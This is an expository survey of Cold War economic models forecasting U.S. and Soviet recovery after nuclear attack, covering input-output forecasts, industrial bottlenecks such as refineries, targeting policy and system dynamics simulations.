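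Winter proposed a smaller role for government. It should publish what it knew about supplies so that people could plan, quickly settle who owned what, and restore money and the courts. To free resources for investment, it could hold earnings above a certain amount in blocked accounts until the emergency was over. It could also use blunt measures, such as moving food to regions that had none or cutting off electricity to factories making things nobody needed. Winter thought people would do much of the rest for their own reasons, because after an attack they and the government would both want the population to survive. In the Second World War, by contrast, the government had to get aircraft and ships from an economy that would otherwise have made something else.

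Winter thought his case was strongest for a heavy attack, such as the symposium's UNCLEX, and for a country that had spent little on preparation. He did not claim to have shown that his approach would work, because nobody had defined the alternatives well enough to estimate their costs and no methods existed for judging their effectiveness. His reliance on private motives is also hard to reconcile with his own account of collapse, in which people pursuing their own survival abandon useful work. He recognised this and wanted government to provide a framework in which private interests would not do social harm, but it was uncertain whether a damaged government could provide one. Gary Hill and Peter Gardiner later built a simulation, in *Managing the U.S. Economy in a Post-Attack Environment* (1979), to examine whether management could make the difference between viability and collapse.

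Winter identified the right question by including time in the model. Simply comparing surviving resources with needs can show that a country has enough factories to recover eventually, but not whether its people can survive until then. Putting reliable numbers into the model has proved much harder. In 1987 Hill found that there was still no definitive quantitative version of Winter's qualitative statement. Damage surveys can help estimate K, but c depends partly on what people will accept before they stop working, and R depends on what a government insists on paying for.

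Researchers still use the idea of a race. Stoutland, Jaworek and Williams (2025) count more than 30 studies of the economic effects of nuclear war from the 1950s to the 1980s in *Global Nuclear Effects*, a paper for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit security organisation. They describe the central question as whether production could recover before people ran out of essentials such as food, water and energy. They note that most of the studies assumed property rights, law enforcement and market incentives would still work. They also point to the spread of "just-in-time" supply, in which firms receive goods only as they need them. A country would begin the race with smaller stocks of any essentials now supplied this way, and so would have less time to rebuild.

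## Industrial models that forecast recovery within years

Input-output models divide the economy into industries and record what each one needs from the others, so they can represent the mismatches that Winter's model left out. Most formal models of the postattack economy from 1958 until the mid-1970s were input-output models. In these models, some industry usually limited production, but the overall forecasts were favourable, and in several of them output returned to its prewar level within about ten years.

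### How an input-output model works

The model starts with a table of coefficients, which are the amounts each industry needs from every other industry to produce one unit of output. Suppose an economy has only two industries, fuel and factories, and each produced 100 units a year before the war.

| To produce one unit of | Fuel needed | Factory goods needed |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Factory goods | 0.4 | 0.3 |

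At prewar output, the two industries together use up 50 units of fuel and 50 units of factory goods. The remaining 50 units of each go to households, the government and new investment, which economists call final demand. The general form of this balance is

x = Ax + f

where x is the list of each industry's output, A is the table of coefficients and f is final demand. Everything an economy produces either goes back into production (Ax) or is left over for final use (f).

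An attack limits how much each industry can produce. Suppose factories and the fuel industry each produced 100 units before the war, and after the attack factories can still produce 60 but the fuel industry only 10. If people still want fuel and goods in the prewar proportions, all output falls to 10 per cent of its prewar level. Five units of fuel and five of goods are left for final use, and five-sixths of the surviving factories stand idle.

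Most analysts allowed the old proportions to change. They used linear programming, which finds the combination of outputs that maximizes a chosen total within the limits. If the chosen total is final output, the solution in this example gives households no fuel. The factories then produce 22.5 units, of which 13.75 are left for final use. That is more than the previous total of 10, but people have nothing to heat their homes with. To rule out such solutions, analysts required minimum amounts of essential goods.

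A model's forecast can depend as much on what it maximises as on the damage. Hill describes a 1965 model by Henry Peskin of the Institute for Defense Analyses, with 76 producing industries. Two-thirds of the population survived the assumed attack, but only a fifth of the output of petroleum products did. Peskin ran three cases with the same attack and the same surviving factories. Gross national product (GNP) was $754 a head in 1958 dollars when the model simply maximised GNP, $348 when final goods had to keep their prewar proportions, and $123 when the model had to allow for a minimum set of consumer needs.

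Real tables also need a lot of data. In *The Role of Interindustry Studies in Economic Intelligence*, an article written for the CIA, Allen warned that only slow and continuous research could fill the gaps. Nobody could collect coefficients from an economy that had been through a nuclear war, so the recovery analysts used peacetime tables, some already several years old.

### Forecasts from 1958 to 1973

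Paul Clark made one of the earliest such forecasts for the 1958 RAND study that Kahn described to Congress. As Hill reports it, Clark assumed that 1,500 megatons would completely destroy the 50 largest metropolitan areas, which held a third of the population and more than half of manufacturing capacity. He used nine sectors and a table for 1952, and assumed each sector's output would be proportional to its surviving capacity, which ranged from 30 to 60 per cent. He calculated that total output in the first year would be 56 per cent of the prewar level, which per head was about the same as in 1929 or 1940. Kahn's statement that the economy might recover to about half its prewar level within a year probably came from this calculation.

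If people had still wanted the prewar mix of goods, the weakest sector would have limited the whole economy to 30 per cent. Clark's higher figure therefore requires the mix to change, and he recognised that the change would be severe. To make even a quarter as much industrial machinery as before, the country would have to stop producing new consumer durables, such as cars, and cut military production to a maintenance level.

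His ten-year forecast depended on how long people would accept low consumption, a political choice that the model took as given. With a constant rate of investment, output reached 89 per cent of its prewar level after ten years. If consumption stayed flat for the first five years, so that more could go into investment, output reached 128 per cent. These figures imply average growth between the first year and the tenth of about 5 per cent a year in the first case and nearly 10 per cent in the second.

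In 1960 Donald Bear and Clark modelled 44 sectors of the economy after a hypothetical attack on the 80 largest manufacturing cities, which destroyed 56 per cent of productive capacity and left 60 per cent of the population alive. They assumed that total output would be half its prewar level, and found that 13 of 23 manufacturing industries could not meet the resulting demand. Demand was 1.93 times the possible supply for instruments and 1.56 times for non-electrical machinery, while the textile industry could produce twice what people would want. If nothing could replace the missing instruments and all demand shrank in proportion, output would have to fall from 50 per cent of the prewar level to about 26 per cent. Bear and Clark also published *The importance of individual industries for defense planning* in the *American Economic Review* in 1961.

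Leonard Bickley, Crane and Edward Pearsall, at the Institute for Defense Analyses, modelled a war in 1975. Hill reports that the heavier attack in their model killed 90 million people and destroyed 34 to 41 per cent of the capital stock. They concluded that survivors might reach a standard of living similar to that of the late 1950s, "if the chaos envisioned after a nuclear attack can be overcome".

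Much of this result comes from the damage estimate. The three analysts tried survivor counts of up to 225 million. If that was roughly the whole prewar population, the attack killed about 40 per cent of it, close to the share of capital destroyed. The analysts said that if people and resources survived in nearly equal proportions, the economy could be as viable per head as before. They used the model to check that no single industry would prevent this, but it treated all workers as interchangeable and free to move anywhere.

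Models with very different designs also gave favourable forecasts. Peter Strell's had only six industries and assumed an exchange in which each side delivered 1,000 one-megaton warheads. In the first year afterwards, the United States had 64 per cent of its pre-war population and a potential GNP of 56 per cent of the pre-war level, or 86 per cent per head. Elwyn Bull's model had 86 industries and covered only the first 90 days. It counted surviving inventories and half-finished goods, which most other models left out. With 56 per cent of the population and 34 per cent of industrial capacity left, the modelled economy still produced the essentials for survival.

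Francis Dresch and Baum of the Stanford Research Institute made the most ambitious forecast in a 1973 report. They modeled attacks of 250 to 1,250 one-megaton weapons, with targets chosen to destroy as much economic value as possible. Later accounts disagree about how long recovery took. Hill quotes the report's own summary, that a return to prewar GNP "requires up to a decade after heavy attacks". Sastry and colleagues describe the result as complete recovery within a decade and a half, whatever the size of the attack, but note that GNP was still below its prewar level nine years after even the smallest attack, 250 megatons.

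These accounts may refer to different versions of the model. The results that Sastry and colleagues reproduce assume that each extra dollar of annual output requires $2 of new capital, but Dresch and Baum also tried $1.50, which makes growth faster. The more detailed version covered only nine years, so any later recovery date from it is an extrapolation. "About ten years" is a fair summary only with those qualifications and the authors' warning that the results were preliminary.

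### When the answer was either zero or nearly everything

A study by J. Wright and B. Smith of the Engineering Strategic Studies Group shows how much these forecasts depended on what industries could do without. Their 1965 model had 78 industries and covered the 132 largest metropolitan areas, which held 83 per cent of industrial capacity. They tested attacks of 6,920 and 10,600 megatons on both military and civilian targets. Hill, relying on an overview by Robert Ayres, reports that 82 per cent of capacity physically survived the smaller attack and 68 per cent the larger one.

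Wright and Smith then calculated how much of that capacity the country could use. They first assumed that every industry needed all its peacetime inputs in fixed amounts. Effective capacity was then zero after both attacks, although more than two-thirds of the country's factories were still standing. They repeated the calculation after removing inputs that they judged an industry could do without in an emergency, and nearly all the surviving capacity became usable.

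The second calculation gives 78 per cent after the smaller attack and 63 per cent after the larger. Hill calls these figures shares of surviving capacity in one passage, but says in another that nearly all surviving capacity was effective. The figures fit the second statement only if they are shares of prewar capacity. In that case, 95 per cent of surviving capacity was effective after the smaller attack and 93 per cent after the larger.

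The two-industry example shows how such a jump can happen. Suppose the attack destroys the whole fuel industry but leaves factories able to produce 60 units. Output is zero if factory goods need any fuel, but all 60 units of capacity can work if the analyst decides that factories can manage without it. The result can also change gradually. With 10 units of fuel left, the largest possible final output is 13.75 units when each factory good needs 0.4 units of fuel, 29.5 when each needs 0.2, and 49 when each needs none.

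Wright and Smith used the same attack, surviving factories and mathematics in both calculations. The difference in results came entirely from their judgement about which inputs were dispensable. Both assumptions are extreme, since some inputs are certainly dispensable and others certainly are not. But the results range from no production to nearly full use of the surviving factories, which gives a government very little idea of whether its economy would work.

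Better data might have narrowed the range, but hardly any existed. At the Stanford Research Institute in the late 1960s, Stephen Allen built a model with 78 producing industries. He meant to reduce its coefficients to reflect emergency methods of production, but Hill reports that Allen left these adjustments out because he lacked complete data.

### What disappears when industries are merged

Models with few industries implicitly make a similar assumption. In the earlier example, factories have 60 per cent of their prewar capacity and the fuel industry has 10 per cent. If the economy needs both in fixed proportions, it can produce only 10 per cent of its prewar output. An analyst who merges the two into a single industry would use their average capacity and forecast output at 35 per cent of the prewar level. This in effect assumes that factories can produce the missing fuel.

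Hill identifies this as a general limitation of input-output models, which treat all products and processes within an industry as perfect substitutes but allow no substitution between industries. The number of industries in the table therefore affects how adaptable the economy appears. Clark's model had only nine sectors, so it treated very different goods as interchangeable and could show only the broadest shortages, such as the one in durable goods. Wright and Smith's model allowed no substitution between its 78 industries, so there were far more points at which a shortage could make it fail.

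A longer table does not completely solve the problem. A 1977 study of the aluminium industry by Block and colleagues, which Hill quotes, examined a table with 367 industries. It found inputs that cost very little but had no suitable substitute. Because the table's coefficients are in dollars, such inputs look unimportant even if production would stop without them. Other inputs were missing altogether, including refractory brick, the heat-resistant material that lines furnaces. The table also recorded capital equipment at the rate it normally wears out, which is a poor guide to how much would be needed to replace a destroyed plant.

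Merging regions has the same effect as merging industries. Suppose 60 per cent of factory capacity and 60 per cent of fuel capacity survive nationally. A national model would estimate output at 60 per cent of the prewar level. But suppose the North has three-quarters of the surviving factory capacity and a quarter of the surviving fuel capacity, the South has the reverse, and nothing can move between them. Each region can then produce only 15 per cent of prewar national output, for a total of 30 per cent. In 1965, after testing 16 attacks that affected Houston, Truppner warned against judging the national economy from aggregated results because they hid such local difficulties.

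### Why the models recovered so fast

Ball and Richelson's collection of essays on war plans, *Strategic Nuclear Targeting*, included a chapter by Kennedy and Lewis titled "On Keeping Them Down; or, Why Do Recovery Models Recover So Fast?" The speed of recovery mattered to attack planners as well as civil defence officials, because an attack meant to cripple an economy would fail if the economy soon recovered.

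The models forecast recovery within years partly because analysts assumed growth. Dresch and Baum wrote that steady recovery after the first two years was "built into the models", and they thought this realistic because firm government controls would suppress political and economic disturbances. Sastry and colleagues objected that central control might not be possible after an attack as large as 1,250 megatons. They also thought a model that could not show stagnation or collapse was of little use to a prudent planner, who would want to know how likely those outcomes were.

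A simplified calculation shows how growth follows from the assumptions. Suppose $2 of new capital adds $1 to annual output, 5 per cent of capital wears out each year, and the country invests 30 per cent of its output. Output then grows by 10 per cent a year (30 ÷ 2 − 5), and an economy that starts at half its prewar size returns to its prewar size in a little over seven years. If each extra $1 of annual output needs only $1.50 of capital, growth is 15 per cent and recovery takes about five years. The calculation includes nothing that could interrupt growth as long as investment stays high.

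Dresch and Baum's own results show such an effect. They assumed that new capital would take two years to build. In one run, 250 megatons fell on petroleum refineries, and GNP was 24 per cent of its prewar level in the first year and 22 per cent in the second. It jumped to 61 per cent in the third year, when the new capital came into use, and was 94 per cent by the fifth. Sastry and colleagues called it "wildly unrealistic" to expect most of the refineries to return at once, especially since rebuilding would take a lot of energy during a severe fuel shortage.

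The model also allocated investment better than any real government could. It divided new capital among industries to maximise the present value of future GNP, as if a planner knew exactly what had survived and what each industry would need for years ahead. Such knowledge is extremely valuable in a model with fixed proportions. Hill reports Bernard Sobin's calculation that the economy surviving a heavy attack on cities could support 151 million people. Investing $295 million in four food-processing industries, including flour and rice milling, raised this to 200 million, at about $6 per additional person. The investment has such a large effect because it goes exactly where the shortage is, and a government that built the wrong mills would gain very little.

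The models assumed that markets would work, and they also left out most of the difficulty of moving people and goods. Dresch and Baum stated that their model could not handle transport bottlenecks. In the economies that Bickley, Crane and Pearsall modelled, a surviving clerk in one state could immediately fill a vacancy for a machinist in another. In the late 1960s, Goen and colleagues compared surviving workers with surviving factories without using a formal model of this kind, and estimated that labour mismatches would reduce manufacturing output by about 20 per cent.

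Dresch and Baum were open about all of this, calling their results "upper limits on potential recovery" and saying they expected actual rates to be lower. As with Winter's model, a favourable result of this kind does not rule out collapse.

### How far people could substitute

A serious defence of the models is that fixed coefficients are too pessimistic. They record what firms bought when supplies were plentiful, and much of that was for convenience or appearance. A factory can stop painting its machines, run at night, or use workers in place of broken equipment. In Peskin's model, extra shifts roughly doubled GNP per head. In a separate study of attacks on individual industries, Pearsall thought a modern economy could overcome selective shortages "rather easily" by finding other suppliers, changing products and processes, and relying more on labour.

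Engineers had also worked out some substitutes in detail. Hill cites a 1980 study by Miller and Stratton that proposed an improvised unit for making diesel from crude oil, which would supply fuel much sooner than rebuilding a normal refinery. Foget and Van Horn had earlier described conventional and unconventional replacements for electric power. These proposals are better evidence than a general belief in ingenuity, because someone can check the materials, skills and time each method requires.

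Later models let industries substitute some inputs for others. In Elliot Wetzler's 1970 model for the Institute for Defense Analyses, 52 of the 82 industries had production functions, formulas that let an industry use more labour when it had less capital. This removed one unrealistic restriction, but extra workers could make up for lost machines more easily than for lost materials. An industry that needed a particular chemical still needed the peacetime amount, however many people it hired. The formulas were also based on peacetime, when no industry had lost half its equipment in a day.

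The right amount of substitution probably depends on how heavy the damage is. Fromm and Movit (1980), in *Development of Analytical Systems for Evaluation of US Reconstitution and Recovery Programs*, advised the Federal Emergency Management Agency that relationships inferred from peacetime would suit light damage. As damage increased, analysts would need tools that let the economy depart considerably from those relationships. A peacetime table was thus least suitable for forecasting recovery from heavy attacks, the forecasts that mattered most to the government.

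Fixed coefficients make a forecast too low and merged industries make it too high, but we have no reason to expect the two errors to cancel. More than twenty years after Clark's forecast, an official paper appended to the 1979 congressional study, available at the Atomic Archive, acknowledged that judging attacks by their effect on national survival and recovery would be more meaningful, but that to date "analytical capabilities have not permitted such analyses".

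The models were more useful for finding shortages than for predicting when recovery would come. Bear and Clark's list of industries showed civil defence officials where to look for them, and an engineer could then investigate whether a substitute existed. The scope for making up a shortage varied greatly between industries. The congressional study at the Atomic Archive found that many industries could raise output substantially by using their plant more intensively, but a typical oil refinery could raise it by only 4 per cent.

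## Bottlenecks and attacks aimed at them

A bottleneck is a scarce input whose loss limits production however much of everything else survives. Because of bottlenecks, the pattern of damage matters as well as the total. In a 1960 study of fuel supplies that Hill reviews, Thayer and Shaner considered a hypothetical 23,000-megaton attack on military targets and population. Afterwards, the oil industry could still supply as much fuel per person as before the war. It could not do so after a 1,344-megaton attack on military targets and refineries, although there was still enough fuel for food production, police and rescue. The larger attack would presumably have reduced demand for fuel by killing more people, but the main difference was that the smaller attack targeted refineries.

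Suppose a country needs fuel and factory goods in fixed proportions and has 100 units of capacity in each industry. An attack that destroys 40 units in each leaves output at 60 per cent. An attack that destroys 80 units of fuel capacity and no factories leaves output at 20 per cent, though the total loss is the same. In most recovery studies, analysts chose an attack and then looked for shortages, so any bottleneck was a by-product of the targeting, whereas an opponent who wanted to prevent recovery would create one on purpose.

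### How few weapons it would take

Richard Goen and colleagues at the Stanford Research Institute examined this possibility in *Analysis of national entity survival* (1967), which considered two attacks set in 1975. According to Hill, the heavier attack killed 89 million of 226 million people and left 52 per cent of industrial capacity. The survivors needed only a fifth of the remaining refining capacity. Demand for processed food exceeded undamaged capacity by 40 per cent, but Goen and colleagues thought repairing lightly damaged plants could close the gap.

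A later study, probably *Critical factors affecting national survival* (1969), counted how many extra weapons would push each industry below the minimum needed for recovery. The count was one for printing and publishing, seven for petroleum and 175 for electrical machinery. For instruments, Hill gives three in his summary and five in his detailed account. These counts measure how easily an attacker could create a shortage, not how much harm the shortage would do. A country could manage with very little printing, but without fuel it could hardly plant crops or deliver food.

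Seven weapons could eliminate such a large surplus of refining capacity because refineries are close together. In 1965 Fernald and colleagues estimated that one weapon could seriously damage 10 per cent of American refining capacity, three could damage 25 per cent, and nine could damage more than half. Damaging every refinery would take 163 weapons.

Laurino and Dresch, also at the Stanford Research Institute, reached a similar result in 1971. They found that attacks designed to destroy the most manufacturing value would not greatly hinder American objectives, but that 12 well-placed one-megaton weapons could reduce refining below demand. On their four-level scale of viability, the Soviet Union could reduce the United States only to the "imbalanced" level unless Soviet objectives changed. The forecast therefore depended on Soviet aims as well as weapons, and an attacker determined to prevent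 recovery might not have the aims that Laurino and Dresch assumed.

### Whether the survivors could work around a shortage

Pearsall was more optimistic. In 1968 he designed attacks against 53 sectors of the economy. An attack on any one of ten sectors could create a shortage severe enough to keep survivors from regaining the 1958 standard of living. But he was confident that substitution and heavy investment could overcome these shortages, and thought that an attack of similar size on the population would do far more harm. He also expected heavy attacks to cause fewer imbalances than light ones, because an attacker could hardly destroy that much industry without killing many of the people who needed its products.

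Pearsall's standard makes some shortages look worse than they would be. His ten vulnerable sectors included refining, steel and instruments, but also tobacco, which people could do without. Some studies of individual industries support his confidence in substitution. In 1971 Bull found that plants making products such as yeasts and vitamins could switch to antibiotics and produce four and a half times as much as the antibiotics plants. Miller and Stratton's improvised diesel unit would cut the wait for fuel from about a year to two and a half months, and would take less than a tenth of the effort of restoring a heavily damaged refinery. Having fuel that early could make a great difference if, as Winter thought, the outcome depended largely on what happened three to nine months after the attack.

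Investment looks less promising because rebuilding has its own bottlenecks. Van Horn estimated in 1972 that after a heavy attack, the construction industry would need nearly three years to restore industry to a minimally acceptable level and eight years to restore the railways. In 1968, he and two colleagues had found that the fullest repair of the basic chemical industry would take about five times as much labour as the industry's new construction used in a normal year. Block and colleagues reported in 1979 that large electric motors in rubber plants took 28 to 32 months to replace, and that only one American firm made a chemical used to coat tyre cords.

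Pearsall's claim is therefore plausible for products that other plants can make with their existing equipment, but much weaker for specialised parts. If a manufacturer needs more than two years to deliver a new motor, a buyer cannot get one in time by paying more. An attacker would also have trouble finding the best targets. Jane Leavitt concluded in 1974 that no mechanical rule could produce a complete list of nationally essential plants, and that analysts had to decide case by case.

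### Rapid shutdown and electronic controls

Some plants could be severely damaged without an explosion nearby if workers abandoned them or shut them down too quickly. McFadden and Bigelow found in 1966 that shutting down a refinery normally took 24 hours or more, and that abandoning one without shutting it down would almost certainly destroy it. After a hurried shutdown, repairs could take a week at a small refinery and several months at a very large one. A blast furnace could take several days to shut down safely. Tate and Billheimer estimated that aluminium plants needed at least 48 hours' warning, and that repairing and restarting them after an unprepared shutdown would take at least two months.

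A surprise missile attack would give operators far less time than that. Workers who left for fallout shelters could save their lives but lose the plant, and a damage estimate based on blast alone would still count it as surviving capacity. A government could order shutdowns during a crisis, but it would lose production if no attack came.

Industry's shift to electronic controls added another weakness. Van Horn and Crain's *Process control instrumentation* (1975) examined the devices that measure and control industrial processes, 45 per cent of which were used in chemicals, refining and electric utilities. Older pneumatic instruments, which work by air pressure, were less vulnerable to attack than electronic ones, and their makers produced almost all the parts themselves. Makers of electronic instruments bought components such as resistors and transistors from suppliers concentrated in northern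 California and around Boston. Van Horn and Crain thought that losing these suppliers could stop production of the instruments for six months or more. They recommended updating the study within five years because industry was adopting electronic controls so quickly.

Electric power had a similar weakness. In 1976 Lambert estimated that control systems in steam power plants would fail at a blast pressure of 3 or 4 psi, while the generating facilities would remain repairable up to about 10 psi. He recommended training operators to run automated systems by hand.

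By 1980 Cannell and Schuert had identified six industries that the literature regarded as essential for survival: food and water, drugs, transport, communications, electricity and petroleum. Several depend on one another. Railway yards, signals and fuel pumps need electricity, and emergency generators need fuel. A shortage in one industry could therefore cause a shortage in another whose own equipment had survived.

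### Ten missiles against the refineries

The 1979 congressional study hosted by the Atomic Archive examined hypothetical attacks on a bottleneck in each superpower's economy. Each side could use only ten missiles and aimed to do as much economic damage as possible, without trying either to kill or to spare civilians. Planners chose refineries because these were vital, vulnerable and slow to replace.

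| | Soviet attack on the United States | American attack on the Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Warheads | 80 of one megaton | 64 of 40 kilotons and 9 of 170 kilotons |
| Total yield | 80 megatons | About 4 megatons |
| Refining capacity destroyed | 64 per cent | 73 per cent |
| Deaths | 3.2 to 5.0 million | 0.8 to 1.5 million |

The American attack destroyed a larger share of refining capacity than the Soviet attack did, with about a twentieth of the explosive yield. The Soviet Union had 59 refineries, including some under construction, while the United States had about 300. Fewer people died in the American attack because Soviet refineries were farther from housing and the American warheads were smaller.

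The calculation assumed that every warhead would explode over its target and destroy it. This overstates the attack's reliability, although an attacker could keep spare missiles ready. But the study also counted a refinery as destroyed only if a warhead hit it directly, even though it expected severe damage out to about 4.3 miles. Fernald and colleagues expected severe damage up to ten miles away, an area more than five times as large. If they were right, the Soviet attack would also have disabled refineries it did not target.

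Restoring the American supply of refined fuel would take years. Farming used only 4 or 5 per cent of the country's petroleum, so the government could keep farms supplied through rationing. The shortage would mostly hurt people and businesses that depended on cars. According to the Atomic Archive, many workers would lose their jobs and uncertainty over prices, credit and contracts would hold back production, but the economy would eventually recover.

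Soviet farming used about a third of the country's petrol and diesel, so food would be a much greater problem. The study predicted that the government would move workers into the fields and perhaps slaughter much of the livestock, but that economic viability would not be at risk. It also predicted that the Soviet system would survive with less drastic changes than the American one, because central planners already had the means to redirect workers and supplies.

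In both countries, the attack caused great hardship without making recovery impossible, but most other industries were intact and undamaged regions could send help. Goen's seven extra weapons would fall on a country that had already lost 89 million people and nearly half its industry. The refinery case is therefore weak evidence of how such a country would cope. Sastry and colleagues did, however, later simulate a larger attack on energy supplies.

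### Planning to prevent an enemy's recovery

American planners also considered Soviet recovery a target. Under National Security Decision Memorandum 242, which President Nixon signed in January 1974, one aim if escalation could not be controlled was to destroy the resources an enemy would need to become a major power again soon after a war. President Carter's Presidential Directive 59 of July 1980 shifted the emphasis towards military forces, their command systems and the industries that directly supported them.

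Attacks meant to delay recovery were hard to plan. To choose between factories, planners needed to know how much the loss of each would delay recovery, but the models could not predict this reliably. Planners could predict the immediate effect of destroying a missile base or an ammunition factory with much more confidence.

Caution also led attack planners and civil defence officials to make opposite assumptions about how well workers would improvise. A planner who wanted to be sure of preventing Soviet recovery had to assume that Soviet workers would improvise well, while an official who wanted to be sure that Americans could recover had to assume that American workers would improvise badly. The gap between these assumptions could be large, since usable capacity in Wright and Smith's model ranged from zero to most of what survived. Both assumptions are reasonable for their purposes, but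 neither is a best estimate of what would happen.

The US government could also be too hopeful by expecting its own economy to recover while its weapons prevented Soviet recovery. Both could happen if the Soviet Union suffered a heavier attack or had worse bottlenecks. The greater concentration of Soviet refineries gives some support to this view, but the congressional study also rated the Soviet political system as better prepared for emergencies. Soviet planners could also target American recovery, and a forecast that ignored this possibility left out the kind of attack most likely to make it wrong.

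Knowledge of bottlenecks could help a government decide what to protect or stockpile, but it could also help an enemy choose targets. Limn's *Systemic Risk* describes how, in the mid-1950s, the Office of Defense Mobilization kept such information on computer tapes, which held the locations of about 20,000 manufacturing plants in target areas and data on the 400 largest power stations.

### Concentration and control since the 1970s

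Neither the Soviet Union nor the United States did much to reduce its bottlenecks by spreading industry out. The Atomic Archive found that Soviet planners had put efficiency and economies of scale ahead of civil defence, and that the United States had no policy of decentralisation. A 1984 chapter in RMI's document collection argued that federal energy policy was making the American energy system more vulnerable, even though alternatives would be more resilient and cheaper.

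Stephens warned in 1970 that refineries were becoming more vulnerable because they were increasingly concentrated, depended on purchased electricity and computers, and kept fewer critical spare parts. Three decades later, the US National Academies reported that companies across the energy industries had moved towards fewer and larger facilities, more automation and smaller stocks of spare parts. The country had built no new refineries since 1978, and the existing ones ran at 93 per cent of capacity on average. Stephens was right about the direction of change, but this does not show how long recovery from a nuclear attack would take.

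The forecast about electronic control needs more qualification, because disabling a control system is different from destroying it. NSTAC, a committee that advised the president on telecommunications, judged in its 1990s *Electric Power Risk Assessment* that a nationwide blackout caused by electronic intrusion was extremely unlikely without a major coordinated attack, but that the risk of short regional disruptions was growing. The National Academies' *Terrorism and the Electric Power Delivery System* (2012) warned that a large, well-planned attack on the grid could have far worse effects than past accidental outages.

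The Colonial pipeline, which carries fuel from the Gulf coast to the north-east, shows the difference between destroying equipment and interrupting its use. In 1970 Goen and two colleagues estimated that three well-placed hits could put the pipeline out of service. In May 2021 its operator shut it down for five days after criminals attacked the company's business computers. Dependence on computers had made a shutdown possible without physical damage, but the undamaged pipeline could also be restarted quickly. Recovery from a failure caused by an AI system would also depend partly on whether equipment was damaged.

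Van Horn and Crain were concerned with the harder case, in which an attack destroyed both the controls and the factories that could replace them. Much of the world's electronics production has since moved to East Asia. Those factories might survive an attack on the United States, but American plants would depend on foreign suppliers and working trade routes for replacements. Just-in-time supply, which Stoutland and colleagues warned about in 2025, adds to the concern because a plant with few spare parts would need those deliveries sooner.

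## Models that included money, government and public confidence

The industrial models assumed that a plant needing a new motor could find a supplier who would accept its money. They also assumed that people could still borrow and enforce contracts, and that markets or a government would send each input where it was most useful. Some analysts admitted that these were large assumptions. In 1966, Norman Hanunian of RAND examined eight hypothetical attacks of 855 to 13,200 megatons and found no reason to expect the economy to fail. But he added, in a passage Hill quotes, that "we have not come to grips at all with severe organizational problems".

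Institutions were also exposed to attack. In 1967 Laurino found that federal administrators, company headquarters and the staff of financial and legal institutions were much more concentrated in the main cities than the population or factories were. In the attack he assumed, 140 million people survived, but he expected only 38 million of them to be "effective" in the first six months.

In a 1978 study for the Federal Preparedness Agency, Pettee thought it most unlikely that the nation would survive an attack on cities and industry, but this conclusion rested on a view of government that the study's model could not test. In the model, total supply in the first year of recovery was $1,045 billion and final demand was only $212 billion, yet sixteen sectors still fell short. Pettee thought that six of these shortages, including those of drugs and railway equipment, could threaten survival, and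 that holding the country's institutions together would take "the most heroic and persistent government effort".

### How a system dynamics model works

System dynamics models included some of these conditions. They simulate an economy with stocks, flows, delays and feedback loops. A stock is anything that accumulates, such as food in warehouses, machines or trained workers, and a flow adds to it or draws it down. In a feedback loop, a change in one quantity affects others, which eventually affect the first. The modeller writes rules for how managers, consumers and officials respond to information that is often out of date, and the computer updates all the quantities every few weeks of simulated time. Supply and demand do not have to balance, so the modelled economy can grow, settle or collapse.

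A hypothetical example shows how feedback can create a threshold. Suppose one unit of machines makes one unit of output a year when people work at full effort. The country invests 15 per cent of its output, and 10 per cent of its machines wear out each year, so the economy grows by 5 per cent a year. Suppose also that if output falls below 70 per cent of its prewar level, morale drops and people work at only 60 per cent of full effort.

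After an attack that destroys 20 per cent of the machines, output is 0.8 and effort stays normal. The economy keeps growing by 5 per cent a year and regains its prewar output in about five years. After an attack that destroys 40 per cent, output would be 0.6 at normal effort, but effort drops and lowers it to 0.36. Investment is then 0.054 units a year, less than the 0.06 that wears out, so machines and output both shrink. If the government raised investment to 20 per cent of output, the stock of machines would grow again, but only by 2 per cent a year.

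The threshold of a 30 per cent loss in this example comes from the rule about morale. A modeller who thought people would keep working normally until output had halved would set the threshold at 50 per cent.

Gary Hill and Peter Gardiner's 1979 model was deliberately simple, with four sectors (plant and equipment, intermediate products, labour and food) and a run of 24 simulated months. Hill and Gardiner used it to study Winter's race between restoring production and using up stocks. They varied the delays in communication, the rules for assigning workers to jobs, the time needed to find and retrain them, and the effect of hunger on their work. Even when enough capacity survived, the outcome depended on how people managed it. They concluded that "the same system can produce both viability and collapse".

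The modellers made little effort to measure these quantities because they first wanted to know whether collapse was possible at all. If it wasn't, precise numbers would not be worth paying for. Their result supports the claim that counting surviving factories is not enough to forecast recovery. It doesn't show how likely collapse would be, or whether a real government could do as well as the simulated one did in the successful runs. According to an abstract at The Black Vault, a website that publishes government documents, the wider study recommended further work on communications, regions with different levels of damage, and social behaviour.

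### Thirteen sectors and a measure of confidence

David Peterson and colleagues built a much larger model for the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which they described in Pugh-Roberts Associates' *Development of a Dynamic Model to Evaluate Economic Recovery Following a Nuclear Attack* (1980). It had eleven producing sectors, households and a government. They took the links between sectors from a 1967 input-output table but let the coefficients vary with technology, finance and shortages. Each sector had a balance sheet that limited how much it could borrow. The government could tax, ration goods, control prices and subsidise industries.

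To represent shortages, Peterson and colleagues used a "soft-minimum" production function. Suppose a factory has enough machines to make 100 units but enough paint for only 50. If every unit needed a fixed amount of paint, the factory would make 50. The soft-minimum function instead converts the ratio of 50 to 100 into an "adequacy" between 0 and 1, and multiplies the 100 units by it. If having half the paint it needs gives the factory an adequacy of 0.95, it makes 95 units. When an essential input runs out, adequacy and output both fall to zero. This was more realistic than Wright and Smith's all-or-nothing assumptions, but someone still had to decide how quickly adequacy should fall for each input.

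The model also included public confidence, which affected how many people worked, how productive they were and how much they saved. Confidence in turn depended partly on how the economy was doing. Peterson and colleagues simulated several balanced attacks, which destroyed the same share of everything.

| Share destroyed | Public confidence | Credit | Result after the initial loss |
|---|---|---|---|
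| 10 per cent | Free to change | Normal | Growth returns to its prewar rate |
| 50 per cent | Free to change | Normal | Output stagnates at a third of its postattack potential |
| 50 per cent | Held at normal | Normal | Growth returns to its prewar rate |
| 50 per cent | Free to change | Easier | Growth resumes, but below its prewar rate |

They concluded that there was a threshold, between 25 and 50 per cent destruction, beyond which the economy would be as vulnerable to its internal dynamics as to nuclear weapons. Recovery was slow even in the successful runs. At a growth rate of 3 per cent a year, an economy that had lost half its output would need about 23 years to regain it.

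Debt could also stop recovery. Peterson and colleagues simulated another attack, which destroyed half of all physical resources, killed a quarter of the population and injured another quarter. They held the psychological effects constant. The economy grew for about three years and then generally declined when firms' debts stayed the same, but it kept growing when the government reduced those debts in proportion to the losses.

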